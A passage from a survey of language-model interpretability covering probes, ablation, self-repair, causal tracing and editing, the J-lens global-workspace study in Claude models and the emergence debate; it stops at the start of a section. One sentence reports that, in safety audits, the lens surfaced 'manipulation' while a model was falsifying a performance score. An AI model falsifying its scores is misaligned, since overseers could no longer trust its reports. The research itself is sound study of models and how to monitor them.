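Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, took 50,000 ordinary sentences and corrupted a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained linear probes on the last token's activations to tell the originals from the corrupted copies. The probes did better than the models' own probabilities at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in tests written by linguists. The probes did worse at separating plausible from implausible sentences, so they were detecting something fairly specific to grammar.

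Wang and colleagues next restricted the probe to a few neurons, their term for the individual numbers in the activations. They selected the most useful 0.01 percent from all layers together, about ten neurons, and the probe still worked well. Probes on random sets of the same size also worked, averaged over 30 draws, but the selected neurons had an advantage that grew as the sets got smaller.

If the probe's direction has a component along many axes of the residual stream, nearly any small set of axes will carry part of the signal. Wang and colleagues suggest that grammaticality may be localised to a few neurons, but their random baseline is more consistent with a signal that is readable almost everywhere and somewhat stronger in some places. The experiment didn't disable any components, so we can't infer much about function from either interpretation. Information about grammar could be spread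 over every layer even if only a few heads compute or use it. The study therefore doesn't contradict the results for maths heads. It does show that a probe on ten well-chosen neurons is poor evidence of localisation without a comparison to ten random ones.

### Heads that get in the way

Ablation can also make a model better. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looked for heads whose removal improves performance on a task. They disabled each head separately, kept the ten best candidates and tried all combinations of up to three. They chose one combination before measuring accuracy on new questions. Accuracy rose for all twelve pairs of model and task, usually by 1 to 3 percentage points. The largest gain was in SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, whose arithmetic score rose from 70.4 to 83.5 percent.

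They also constructed a small example in which training would produce such a head. In task A, the right answer depends on an input V, and another input U is irrelevant. In task B, the answer includes aU. Both tasks share one coefficient w for U, and U is always 1 or −1, so the squared errors due to U are

task A: w²

task B: (a − w)²

Training on both tasks equally gives w = a/2 and an error of a²/4 on each task. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, in their simplified attention model, training concentrates this coefficient in one head. Removing the head reduces the error on A to zero and raises the error on B to a². They do not claim that this explains the gains in real language models.

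The example matters for localisation because it shows that a trained network can be a compromise between tasks. Ablation measures a head's net effect on one task. A head with no measurable effect on maths might contribute nothing, or it might help with some problems and interfere with others.

### Tracing facts and editing them

Researchers tried to localise facts before they tried to localise whole abilities. Geva and colleagues (2021) proposed that MLP layers act as key-value memories, where the key is the input pattern a neuron responds to and the value is its output vector. Meng and colleagues (2022) then looked for individual facts with *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. They ran a prompt about a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for the tower's name, so that the model no longer answered "Paris". They then repeated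 the noisy run many times, each time restoring one activation from the first run. If the model answered "Paris" again, that activation was enough to recover the fact. Restoring MLP activations in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, was especially effective.

Meng and colleagues used this result to decide where to edit. Their method, ROME, changes one MLP's parameters so that, for example, the key for the Eiffel Tower produces a new value that makes the model place the tower in Rome. Such edits worked, which seemed to confirm that the fact had been stored in the edited MLP.

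If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best in the layers where tracing finds the strongest effect. Hase and colleagues (2023) tested this and, according to Nguyen and colleagues, found that the tracing results did not identify the best MLP layers to edit.

This is less surprising given that each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose layer 7 normally supplies the direction for "Paris". An edit to layer 3 could write a strong "Rome" direction before layer 7 runs, and an edit to layer 12 could cancel "Paris" and add "Rome" afterwards. Either might work as well as editing layer 7. So a successful edit shows that a layer can override a fact, and tracing shows that an activation carries enough information to recover it, but neither establishes that the fact is stored only in that layer.

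Editing methods still use causal tracing, and Barez and colleagues list MEMIT (2023) and AlphaEdit (2025) as examples. Other researchers have looked for units smaller than a layer. According to the same survey, Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that information about factual associations flows mainly through a limited set of directions in late MLPs. The entity cells in Qwen are in the earliest layers, which would fit a sequence in which early layers identify the subject and later ones supply the fact. Yona and colleagues also changed activations during a single run rather than editing the model permanently, so their results concern how the model retrieves a fact and don't depend on whether new parameters can overwrite it.

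### Self-repair

All of these experiments rely on the rest of the network behaving as before when a component is disabled. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) showed that when one attention layer was disabled during factual recall, another layer compensated for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might teach it to compensate. The paper also showed that late MLP layers normally reduce the score of the most probable token, which could produce compensation without any spare component. If a head adds 3 to the score for "Paris" and a later MLP responds by subtracting 1, disabling the head removes both effects, and the score falls by only 2.

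*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect for individual heads. A head's *direct effect* is what its own output contributes to the score of the correct next token. Self-repair is the part of this contribution that the model recovers:

self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If the direct effect falls by 3 and the score falls by only 1, self-repair is −1 − (−3) = 2. The researchers replaced each head's output with its output on other text, and averaged the results over the 2 percent of tokens on which the head had mattered most. Many heads in later layers showed imperfect self-repair. Some of these heads were in the last layer, where no later head or MLP can compensate. The rescaling before the unembedding step is one possible explanation, because removing a head's output can shorten the final vector, and rescaling then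 enlarges what is left.

Self-repair can make a localised function look distributed. If a second attention head takes over only when the first fails, disabling either one leaves the model's score almost unchanged, but disabling both destroys the ability.

The compressed-sensing method would probably miss such a pair too. Its equation adds up the separate effects of heads and treats any interaction as noise. If each run disables a random 2 percent of heads, it has about a 1 in 2,500 chance (0.02 × 0.02) of disabling both heads in a given pair, so this would rarely happen in 100 runs. The method is therefore good at finding heads that have no backup, but if it finds none for some ability, that ability may still depend on a few heads that do have backups.

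### From location to mechanism

Bair and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping the heads that mattered for a task and disabling most of the others, and found that the model performed poorly. The heads were necessary but not sufficient. The two maths heads in Llama 8B suggest why. According to Nikankin and colleagues, one mostly attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Heads like these could bring the numbers to where later layers need them without doing any of the adding, and arithmetic would still fail if they were disabled.

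A localisation result can thus predict what will break when a component fails, on prompts like those in the test, but it doesn't explain how the model does the task. Barez and colleagues make the more general point that a component with a strong causal effect may be only a small part of the mechanism. The result may also fail to hold at later training checkpoints. Barez and colleagues cite work by Tigges and colleagues (2024), who found that the components that carry out an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm persists.

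## Evidence for a shared central workspace

The components that a task depends on might share their results through a workspace, a small part of the residual stream that many functions rely on. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presented evidence that Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, has such a workspace. The idea of a workspace comes from neuroscience.

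### Global workspace theory

In 1988, Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory, which describes the brain as a collection of specialised processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, that work in parallel and largely in isolation. In this theory, they cooperate through a *global workspace*, which takes in a small amount of information at a time and makes it available to all of them. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later proposed a neural mechanism in which neurons with long-range connections, densest in regions such as the prefrontal cortex, amplify one piece of information and share it across the cortex.

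Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the paper and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The other contributors are Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, mostly at the non-profit Eleos AI Research, and Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind.

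Butlin and colleagues divide the theory into four conditions:

- *Modules*: the system has specialised parts that do sophisticated work in parallel.
- *Bottleneck*: these parts connect to a workspace with limited capacity.
- *Broadcast*: whatever is in the workspace reaches all of the parts.
- *Selection*: what enters the workspace next depends on what is already there.

Dehaene and Naccache also expect *ignition*. About a quarter of a second after a person sees something, brain activity either surges and spreads or dies away. A picture at the threshold of perception can cause either response on different occasions, but rarely anything in between.

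The theory equates entry into the workspace with consciousness, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models have subjective experience. Transformers are not designed to have modules or a workspace, so any model that has either must have developed it during training.

### The Jacobian lens

Information in a workspace should be available for many uses, including speech. Gurnee and colleagues therefore first looked for directions in the residual stream that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, immediately or later.

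Suppose a researcher changes the vector at layer ℓ and token position t very slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vectors at that position and at later ones. If the change is small enough, the shift is proportional to it, and a matrix of derivatives called the *Jacobian* gives the proportions. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, uses the average of this matrix:

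J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) ÷ ∂h(ℓ, t)

The average covers all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts, which removes effects that depend on the context. For example, a push in some direction might raise the score of "France" by 1 in every context, but raise that of "Paris" by 3 in half of them and lower it by 3 in the other half. The average effect is 1 for "France" and 0 for "Paris", so the lens associates the direction with "France".

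To read an activation, the researcher replaces all the remaining layers with J(ℓ) and then applies the model's usual final step:

lens(h) = softmax( W · norm( J(ℓ) h ) )

The lens ranks every token in the vocabulary. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" ranks highly in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In safety audits, the lens has shown words such as "manipulation" while a model was falsifying a performance score.

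An older method, the *logit lens*, leaves out J(ℓ), in effect assuming that every layer uses the same coordinates. Its readings are similar near the end of the model but much less intelligible in earlier layers. Another method, the *tuned lens*, trains a map from each layer to the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tended to skip the intermediate steps and show the answer.

Each token has its own *J-lens vector*, which is one row of W·J(ℓ). There are more tokens than dimensions, so the vectors overlap, and with enough of them one could describe almost any activation. The *J-space* is much narrower. It contains only the vectors that one can build from a few J-lens vectors with no negative weights:

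h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a(k)v(k), with every a ≥ 0

An activation's J-space component is the closest match to it that can be made by combining at most k directions taken from the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues usually set k to 25 or less. The rest of the activation lies outside the J-space. A sparse autoencoder describes activations in a similar way, but it has to learn its directions. The J-space component accounts for no more than 10 percent of the variance in the model's activations at any layer.

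### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the strengths of two concepts. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the two J-lens vectors, and V⁺ its pseudoinverse, which recovers the two strengths c from an activation:

c = V⁺h

h (new) = h + V(c swapped − c)

If "spider" has a strength of 3 and "ant" 0.2, the swap gives "spider" 0.2 and "ant" 3. Everything at right angles to both vectors stays the same. When the researchers made this swap at every position in the prompt about the animal that spins webs, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

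Researchers also tested words that the model was about to say. When asked to think of a sport and then name it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Soccer", but when they swapped "Soccer" and "Rugby" inside the model, it answered "Rugby". In another experiment, they told the model that a thought might have been placed in its activations, and added the vector for a concept such as "lightning" while it read the prompt. In most trials the model named the right concept, and it didn't say the word earlier in its reply.

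These results follow partly from the method, since the lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output. The spider example is stronger evidence because the word "spider" never appears in the output. Gurnee and colleagues repeated that test on 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, and counted a swap as successful if the answer that fitted the new concept became the model's most probable answer. Swaps succeeded in 54 percent of trials with Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models tested, and in 70 percent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

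Gurnee and colleagues tested whether swapping in the "ant" vector changes the answer directly, which could happen if the vector contains some of the direction for "6". They compared swapping the intermediate concepts with swapping the answers themselves, starting at different depths. The intermediate swap took effect about 17 percent earlier, which fits a model that first identifies the animal and then retrieves the number of legs.

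Sums with several steps show the same order. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens readings in Opus 4.5 put 21 at the top first, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. (Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth.)

To test whether a direction outside the J-space might work just as well, the researchers made concept vectors without using the lens. For the naming task, they recorded the model's activations on "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. For the two-step questions, they averaged activations over prompts that implied the same intermediate concept in different ways. They then split each vector into its J-space component and a remainder, and swapped each part separately.

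| | Naming a chosen item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in the J-space component | 6–7% | 10–15% |
| Success with J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Success with the J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Success with the rest | 5% | 28% |
| Success with the rest, J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

A change succeeded in the naming task if the new item was among the model's five most probable answers, while in the two-step questions the new answer had to be the most probable. The researchers scaled all the changes in the naming task to the same size, so the J-space component's greater success wasn't due to a larger change.

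The last row tests whether the part outside the J-space has its effect through the J-space. Later layers might recognise a concept from the outside part and write it back into the J-space. When the researchers prevented this by holding the relevant J-lens strengths at their usual values, the success rate on two-step questions fell from 28 to 6 percent. The small component inside the J-space evidently accounts for most of the effect in both tasks.

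### One representation, many uses

A workspace must also make the same information available to different processes. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping "France" for "China" in prompts that asked for the country's capital, language or continent. The same swap changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that if Claude kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit would have changed at most one answer.

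The full test was less successful. It covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each category and twelve swaps per question, for a total of 192 trials. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 trials (40 percent), and doubling its strength raised this to 101 (53 percent).

Swaps worked best for countries, whose J-lens vectors were strongly active before the intervention, and poorly for number words, whose vectors were weakly active. Gurnee and colleagues give two possible reasons. The model may process small numbers outside the workspace, or it may represent them in the workspace along directions that differ from the J-lens vectors for the number words. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, so it shows that some concepts have a widely shared representation but not how many do.

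Nanda explains why a model might need shared representations. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" and other facts at the token "Jordan", before it has processed the text that determines which facts it needs. Many later components might use "basketball", so it helps if the same direction always represents the concept. In some contexts the model will output the word, which would explain why a method based on the output can find that direction. But if only one component writes a piece of information and only one reads it, they can use a private direction that the lens may miss.

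The model's parameters also provide evidence about broadcasting. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the next MLP and compared the size of its output with the size for random directions. In the workspace layers, the output for J-lens vectors reached about 10 times the size for random directions, while the output for individual neurons' output directions stayed close to it.

They also disabled the 1 percent of attention heads that most strongly and accurately copy J-lens vectors from one token position to another. The model's most probable next token changed at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent when they disabled random heads from the same layers. But the model named an injected concept far less often, at a rate of 0.09 instead of 0.54, and disabling random heads caused no such fall. A small set of heads therefore seems to carry much of this information between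 positions.

Butlin and colleagues point out that the J-lens selects directions by their effect on the output, so it would be expected to find directions with large effects inside the model. The strong response of the MLPs is therefore weaker evidence of a common broadcasting system than it first appears. They consider the evidence from the attention heads more relevant but still inconclusive, because the scores are averages and each head might transport only fragments of the J-space.

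### Tasks that bypass the J-space

If the J-space resembles a global workspace, routine processing should not need it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages without naming their language and asked it to name the language, answer a question that depended on the language, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. They then swapped, for example, "Spanish" and "French" in the J-space.

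With the swap in place, the model called a Spanish passage French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could detect a French sentence inserted into it. Across eight passages, the answers in the first two tasks matched the swapped-in language on essentially every trial, while the other two tasks were largely unaffected. Lens readings contained the name of the language about equally often in all four tasks, so a word's presence in the J-space doesn't show that the model is using it.

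The researchers made the swap only at the question's tokens, so when the model continued the passage, its attention heads could still read the unaltered "Spanish" directions at the passage's tokens. The result shows that naming the language depended on the altered directions, but continuing the text might have depended on the same kind of direction in the passage.

In another experiment, information appeared in the J-space only when a task called for it. To continue text with a fixed line width, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, no numbers appeared in the lens readings. When the researchers asked for the line length, numbers appeared, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the number's first letter, the swap changed the answer from F to S, although the model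 never stated the number. The swap did not affect where the model broke lines.

Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the J-space as a whole. At every token, over a band of layers, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors, except those for words among the model's ten most probable next tokens. They tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks, widening the band of layers to make the ablation heavier:

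- Five tasks were almost unaffected, even by the heaviest ablation: multiple-choice questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment and judging grammar.
- Seven fell well below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5: two-step questions, analogies, deciphering a simple code, summarising, trivia questions, translation and writing sonnets.
- The other two used the same maths problems. The model did much better under ablation when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly.

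The maths result fits the workspace account, since a model that writes down intermediate steps doesn't need to hold them internally. The rest of the pattern has another possible explanation. All five unaffected tasks involve choosing, classifying or copying, while the seven in the second group require the model to produce its own words. Removing directions linked to words might damage that ability whether or not a task needs flexible reasoning. Sparing the most probable next tokens reduces this problem but doesn't protect words the model will need later.

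It is also unclear which tasks should count as automatic. Anthropic lists simple factual recall among the abilities that do not involve the J-space, yet trivia questions were among the tasks on which performance fell. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space, but the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition. They acknowledge that they cannot yet predict which tasks will depend on the J-space.

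### Where the J-space is active and how much it holds

The readings behave like those of a workspace only from roughly layer 38 to layer 92, where the same concepts tend to persist from one token to the next. In earlier layers, the readings are mostly noise. In the last few layers, they change to the word the model is about to produce.

These observations all use the lens, which may just work badly in the early layers. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran a test that does not need it. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and ended them with a blend of the input vectors for two countries:

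e = (1 − α)·e(B) + α·e(A)

They increased α gradually from 0 to 1 and measured how far the activation at each layer had moved from its value for pure B to its value for pure A:

share = (h(α) − h(0))·d ÷ |d|², where d = h(1) − h(0)

The researchers used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In the early layers, the share rose roughly in line with α, so a blend with 30 percent of country A gave a share of around 0.3. From about layer 38, the share stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them. Even with the most ambiguous blends, the middle and late layers usually favoured one country or the other, depending on the sentence.

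Dehaene and Naccache objected that an early draft did not demonstrate ignition, and they proposed a test with graded inputs. They think the new result points towards a system with limited capacity. The result is also independent evidence that something changes around layer 38. But Gurnee and colleagues note that Janiak and colleagues had already found similar sharp boundaries in the middle layers of other models, so the switching may be a more general property of those layers that does not require a workspace.

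To estimate the workspace's capacity, Gurnee and colleagues added J-lens vectors to the description of an activation until another vector improved the description no more than a random direction would. In the workspace layers, this took about 25 vectors. Human working memory typically holds three or four items, so 25 looks like a loose bottleneck. However, several vectors may describe the same thing. For example, after the model read only the word "shark", its lens readings included "whale", "fish", "swimming" and "ocean".

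A test with lists gave a lower figure. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at any comma, and only one or two at a single layer. When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 words on the list appeared in the J-space after the model had read only the first few. The J-space apparently represented the category through its members. When the list switched from animals to colours, the animals disappeared from the J-space within a few words.

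Tasks also competed to some extent. The model could keep two concepts active at the same token but had difficulty with multi-step arithmetic while keeping another concept active. Dehaene and Naccache describe the loss in performance as moderate and say it is unclear whether the limits resemble those of the human workspace. Butlin and colleagues add that counting J-lens vectors misses any concept that has no vector, so the true capacity might be larger.

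### Concepts without a single word

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it cannot directly represent a concept that takes several tokens. "Prompt injection", for example, shows up as two separate words. Butlin and colleagues also note that "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" each have a vector, although the model may have only one concept of a dog. They suggest that the J-space partly overlaps with a true workspace, and that a better approximation of that workspace would make the results more convincing.

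Some sparse-autoencoder features close to the J-space produced an even stronger response in the next MLP than J-lens vectors did, at least in the early workspace layers. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the features may be closer to the directions the model uses. They have begun to derive vectors for longer phrases. Their method gives only a list of active words, so a reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates these concepts.

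A model's vocabulary affects what the lens can find. Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, has single tokens for several Chinese phrases. Nanda and two colleagues found that tokens for phrases like "what does it mean" ranked highly after ambiguous text, such as a line that might belong to a poem. When they steered the activations away from the directions for these tokens, the model recognised puns and wordplay less often. They consider the result preliminary, partly because steering can disrupt a model generally.

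### What averaging selects for

The Jacobian of a neural network differs from one context to another, and an average need not resemble any of the matrices that went into it. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length 1, they write the size of the averaged response as a product:

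|Jv| = a(v) × ρ(tokens) × ρ(contexts)

Here a(v) is the average size of the response to a small push along v. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. The first measures how steady the response is across later tokens, and the second measures how consistent it is across contexts. If a push always produces the same response of size 2, both factors are 1 and the product is 2. If the response still has size 2 but reverses direction at each token, it cancels out and the product is close to 0.

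The researchers tested the theory on small transformers trained to predict artificial sequences. Three hidden states determined the tokens in each sequence, and the researchers controlled how long each state persisted and how fast it changed. When only persistence varied, the lens ranked the states in the predicted order with every seed. When only the speed of change varied, the ranking matched the prediction with every seed in the first layer and with all but one in the second. The researchers have not tested the theory's predictions in a large language model.

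Variance does not appear in the formula, and Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens selects can account for almost any share of the variance, so the J-space's share of less than 10 percent should not be surprising. The lens also favours information that stays the same over many tokens, such as a document's topic, over information that changes with every word, such as parts of speech. Gurnee and colleagues found that the features outside the J-space mostly concern syntax and bookkeeping, but some of that division may come from the lens rather than from how the model organises its processing. Ostrow and colleagues propose variants of the lens that pick out faster-changing information, which could help settle this.

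Ostrow and colleagues' theory does not explain the results of the swaps. The lens selects the "France" direction because it tends to make the model say "France", but this does not imply that replacing it with the "China" direction will change "Paris" to "Beijing". Ostrow and colleagues say they are not arguing against the existence of a workspace.

### Tests on other models

Nanda and his colleagues repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 prompts to compute the lens. The results were mixed:

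- Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported.
- Instructions to think about something affected the J-space with moderate success.
- The layers again formed blocks, but the workspace seemed to consist of two or three overlapping bands.
- Tests with several languages and with misspelled words worked.
- Tests with rhyme and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the experiments or because Qwen is a weaker model.

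On the two-step questions, which are the most important case, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. One possible explanation is that the model represents "Paris" as roughly "France" plus a direction for "is a capital". It could then compute "French" and "capital" in parallel and add them, without identifying the country first. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and had too many pairs like this. He rejects the explanation for Claude, because there swapping the intermediate concept worked better at a depth where swapping the answer still had little effect. Still, the replication on Qwen did not reproduce the main evidence for step-by-step reasoning.

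Nanda finds the overall evidence for some kind of working memory overwhelming, but he isn't convinced of all the detailed properties that Gurnee and colleagues attribute to it. He gives no strong opinion on whether it resembles a global workspace.

Another problem, raised by Dehaene and Naccache, is that loops between brain regions sustain activity in the human workspace, whereas information passes through a transformer's layers only once for each token. One possible reply is to treat successive layers as successive moments in time. A transformer also takes each token it produces as new input, which forms a much slower loop. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether depth is similar enough to recurrence for the comparison to work.

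Some transformers do have loops. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, applied the lens to two of them and compared them with an ordinary model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Ouro runs its 48 layers four times for each token, and Huginn runs a block of four layers any chosen number of times (16 in these tests). Wang and Reid concluded that both looped models have a workspace in the part that repeats, but that the two workspaces behave differently.

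The researchers followed the concept "Italy" through a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. In Qwen, the lens could carry the concept across 39 layers, even though the carried vector predicted the model's next token only 2 percent of the time. This fits Ostrow and colleagues' theory, in which averaging removes most of the response and keeps a few consistent directions. In Ouro, the lens could carry "Italy" to the end of a loop but not into the next one. Ouro's training requires the state at the end of every loop to be readable as a prediction, and the next loop encodes the concept again. To change a concept permanently, the researchers had to intervene in all the remaining loops.

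Concepts in Huginn persisted through all 16 repetitions, but Wang and Reid found that the model was recomputing them from the input, which it receives again at every repetition, rather than storing them. When they altered concepts that Huginn had worked out itself, the new words appeared in its answers 98 percent of the time. But in 97 attempts, Huginn never named a concept that they had injected from outside, whereas Ouro could. They link this difference to Ouro's training at the end of each loop, but the two models differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot establish the cause.

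These results weaken the objection that a workspace needs recurrence, since ordinary and looped models show similar effects. They also show that a model can have some properties of a workspace without having others. Huginn's answers depend on concepts that researchers can find and change, but it cannot report every concept they add.

### Central in function, distributed in substrate

Gurnee and colleagues concede that they have not found separate modules outside the J-space. Without modules, it is hard to say what global broadcast would mean, because there is no definite set of recipients. Butlin and colleagues therefore distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for report, reasoning and many other uses, and they consider the evidence for it strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form one unified stream, with common mechanisms that control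 what enters and how it affects the rest of the model. They see signs of this but are not yet convinced. The strongest is that the stream also connects specialised modules, as global workspace theory says it does in the brain, and there is little evidence for this.

The comparison with the brain also fails at the level of neurons. The original theory predicts special workspace neurons with long-range connections, but Dehaene and Naccache point out that the J-space has no neurons of its own. Its directions run across the same units that carry all the other information in the residual stream, and in the workspace layers they extend into most of the stream's dimensions. Nobody could therefore remove the J-space by deleting a group of neurons without also affecting the other information.

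The J-space is central in the sense that different tasks depend on the same small set of directions. Changing one direction can alter the answers to questions about a country's capital, language and continent, while changes of the same size outside the J-space have much less effect on what the model reports. But the code is distributed. Attention heads that copy J-lens vectors may be a more localised part of the system, but they transport the information rather than store it.

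## Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

Real models have produced results similar to the example in which only the largest of five models can add. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites a test of three-digit addition on which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1 percent, one with 13 billion scored 8 percent and one with 175 billion scored 80 percent. Many researchers would call this ability *emergent*, but others think the jump comes from how the test is scored. Researchers also disagree about what "emergent" means.

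### Three definitions

The physicist Philip Anderson popularised the idea of emergence in his 1972 essay "More Is Different". According to Krakauer and colleagues, "different" refers to the new variables and laws that describe a large system as a whole. One could in principle describe water by the position and momentum of every molecule. Fluid dynamics instead uses a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, and can predict how the water flows without reference to molecules.

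In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) trace their definition of emergence to Anderson's essay, but applying it requires only test scores showing that larger models have an ability that smaller ones lack. They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. The definition depends on what counts as having an ability, since a model that answers 8 percent of addition problems correctly can evidently add a little.

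Krakauer and colleagues want to reserve the word for cases where a network's success comes with a new and simpler internal organisation. They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

- *Scaling*: adding more parts produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
- *Criticality*: the system changes rapidly, as water does when it freezes, and its new state needs a new description.
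- *Compression*: the system forms a compressed internal representation and uses it.
- *Novel bases*: it finds a small "alphabet" of elements from which it can build everything else.
- *Generalisation*: what it learned for one task helps it with different ones.

On this definition, a sudden jump is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Fluid dynamics describes water well without any jump. A program that lacks its last loop fails completely and works once somebody adds it, but nobody would call that emergent. Krakauer and colleagues also doubt the comparison with freezing. Temperature is a single quantity, whereas the "scale" of a language model combines billions of interdependent parameters with an enormous amount of text. If the text already contains most of what a task requires, they see less reason to call the ability emergent.

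The addition scores therefore meet Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence, but they don't show whether the ability is emergent under Krakauer and colleagues' definition, which requires looking inside the network. The dispute about metrics concerns the first definition, which is based on scores.

### The evidence from 2022

Wei and colleagues collected results from models that Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and others had built by 2022. Most of the tests used *few-shot prompting*, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new question. The table lists some of the model sizes at which they reported an ability first appearing.

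| Ability | Model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after fine-tuning to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Exam questions in 30 subjects (MMLU) | Chinchilla | 70 billion |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Answering truthfully where people often hold false beliefs (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion |
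| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | PaLM | 540 billion |

The WiC result shows that the flat part of a curve can be misleading. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size when given one example. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be responsible and proposed training a different kind of model. PaLM later succeeded with the same basic design and about three times as many parameters.

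Some techniques also began to help only once models reached a certain size. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering improved its results on maths problems only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more. Fine-tuning on written instructions improved performance on new tasks in models of about 100 billion parameters but worsened it in models of 8 billion or fewer. However, another group soon achieved the improvement in much smaller models of a different type.

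The sizes in the table are now mainly of historical interest. Wei and colleagues warned that better training data can lower the scale at which an ability appears. Within a year, Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" anticipated the objection that sudden improvements may result from the choice of metric. On six tasks where small models scored near chance, their loss on the correct answers was already improving with scale. Scoring only the final answer could therefore hide gradual progress. The paper describes this as at best an incomplete explanation, because sudden improvements also occurred on tasks where the model only has to choose between given answers.

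### The metric argument, premise by premise

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the objection into a mathematical model. It starts from the premise that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, for example as

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with α below zero

The probability of getting one token right is then p = exp(−loss), which rises just as smoothly.

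The next premise is that the metric gives credit only if every token of the answer is right. If the answer has k tokens and errors are independent, the probability of full marks is

exact match = p^k

Errors in real answers are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, so this is an approximation. The table shows the calculation for a ten-token answer.

| Accuracy per token | Expected wrong tokens | Exact-match rate | Chance that a 100-question test reads zero |
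|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 | 91% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.03 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 | practically none |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 | practically none |

The expected number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the exact-match rate stays near zero at first, then rises by more than 0.3 and then by more than 0.5.

The last column concerns another premise, that tests are often too small to detect rare successes. A model with an exact-match rate of 0.001 will usually score zero on a test with 100 questions, but would normally get about ten right on a test with 10,000. Developers also train few very large models, so the curve may have only one or two points where it is rising, which makes the rise look even more abrupt.

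Multiple-choice questions don't require long answers, but their scoring has a threshold. If there are two options and a model's probability for the right one rises from 0.48 to 0.52, its score goes from 0 to 1. The *Brier score* is a continuous alternative. For two options, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right answer, so in this example it improves only from 0.27 to 0.23.

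If these premises hold, scores can jump without a sudden change in the model, but the premises don't rule out such changes.

### How Schaeffer and colleagues tested it

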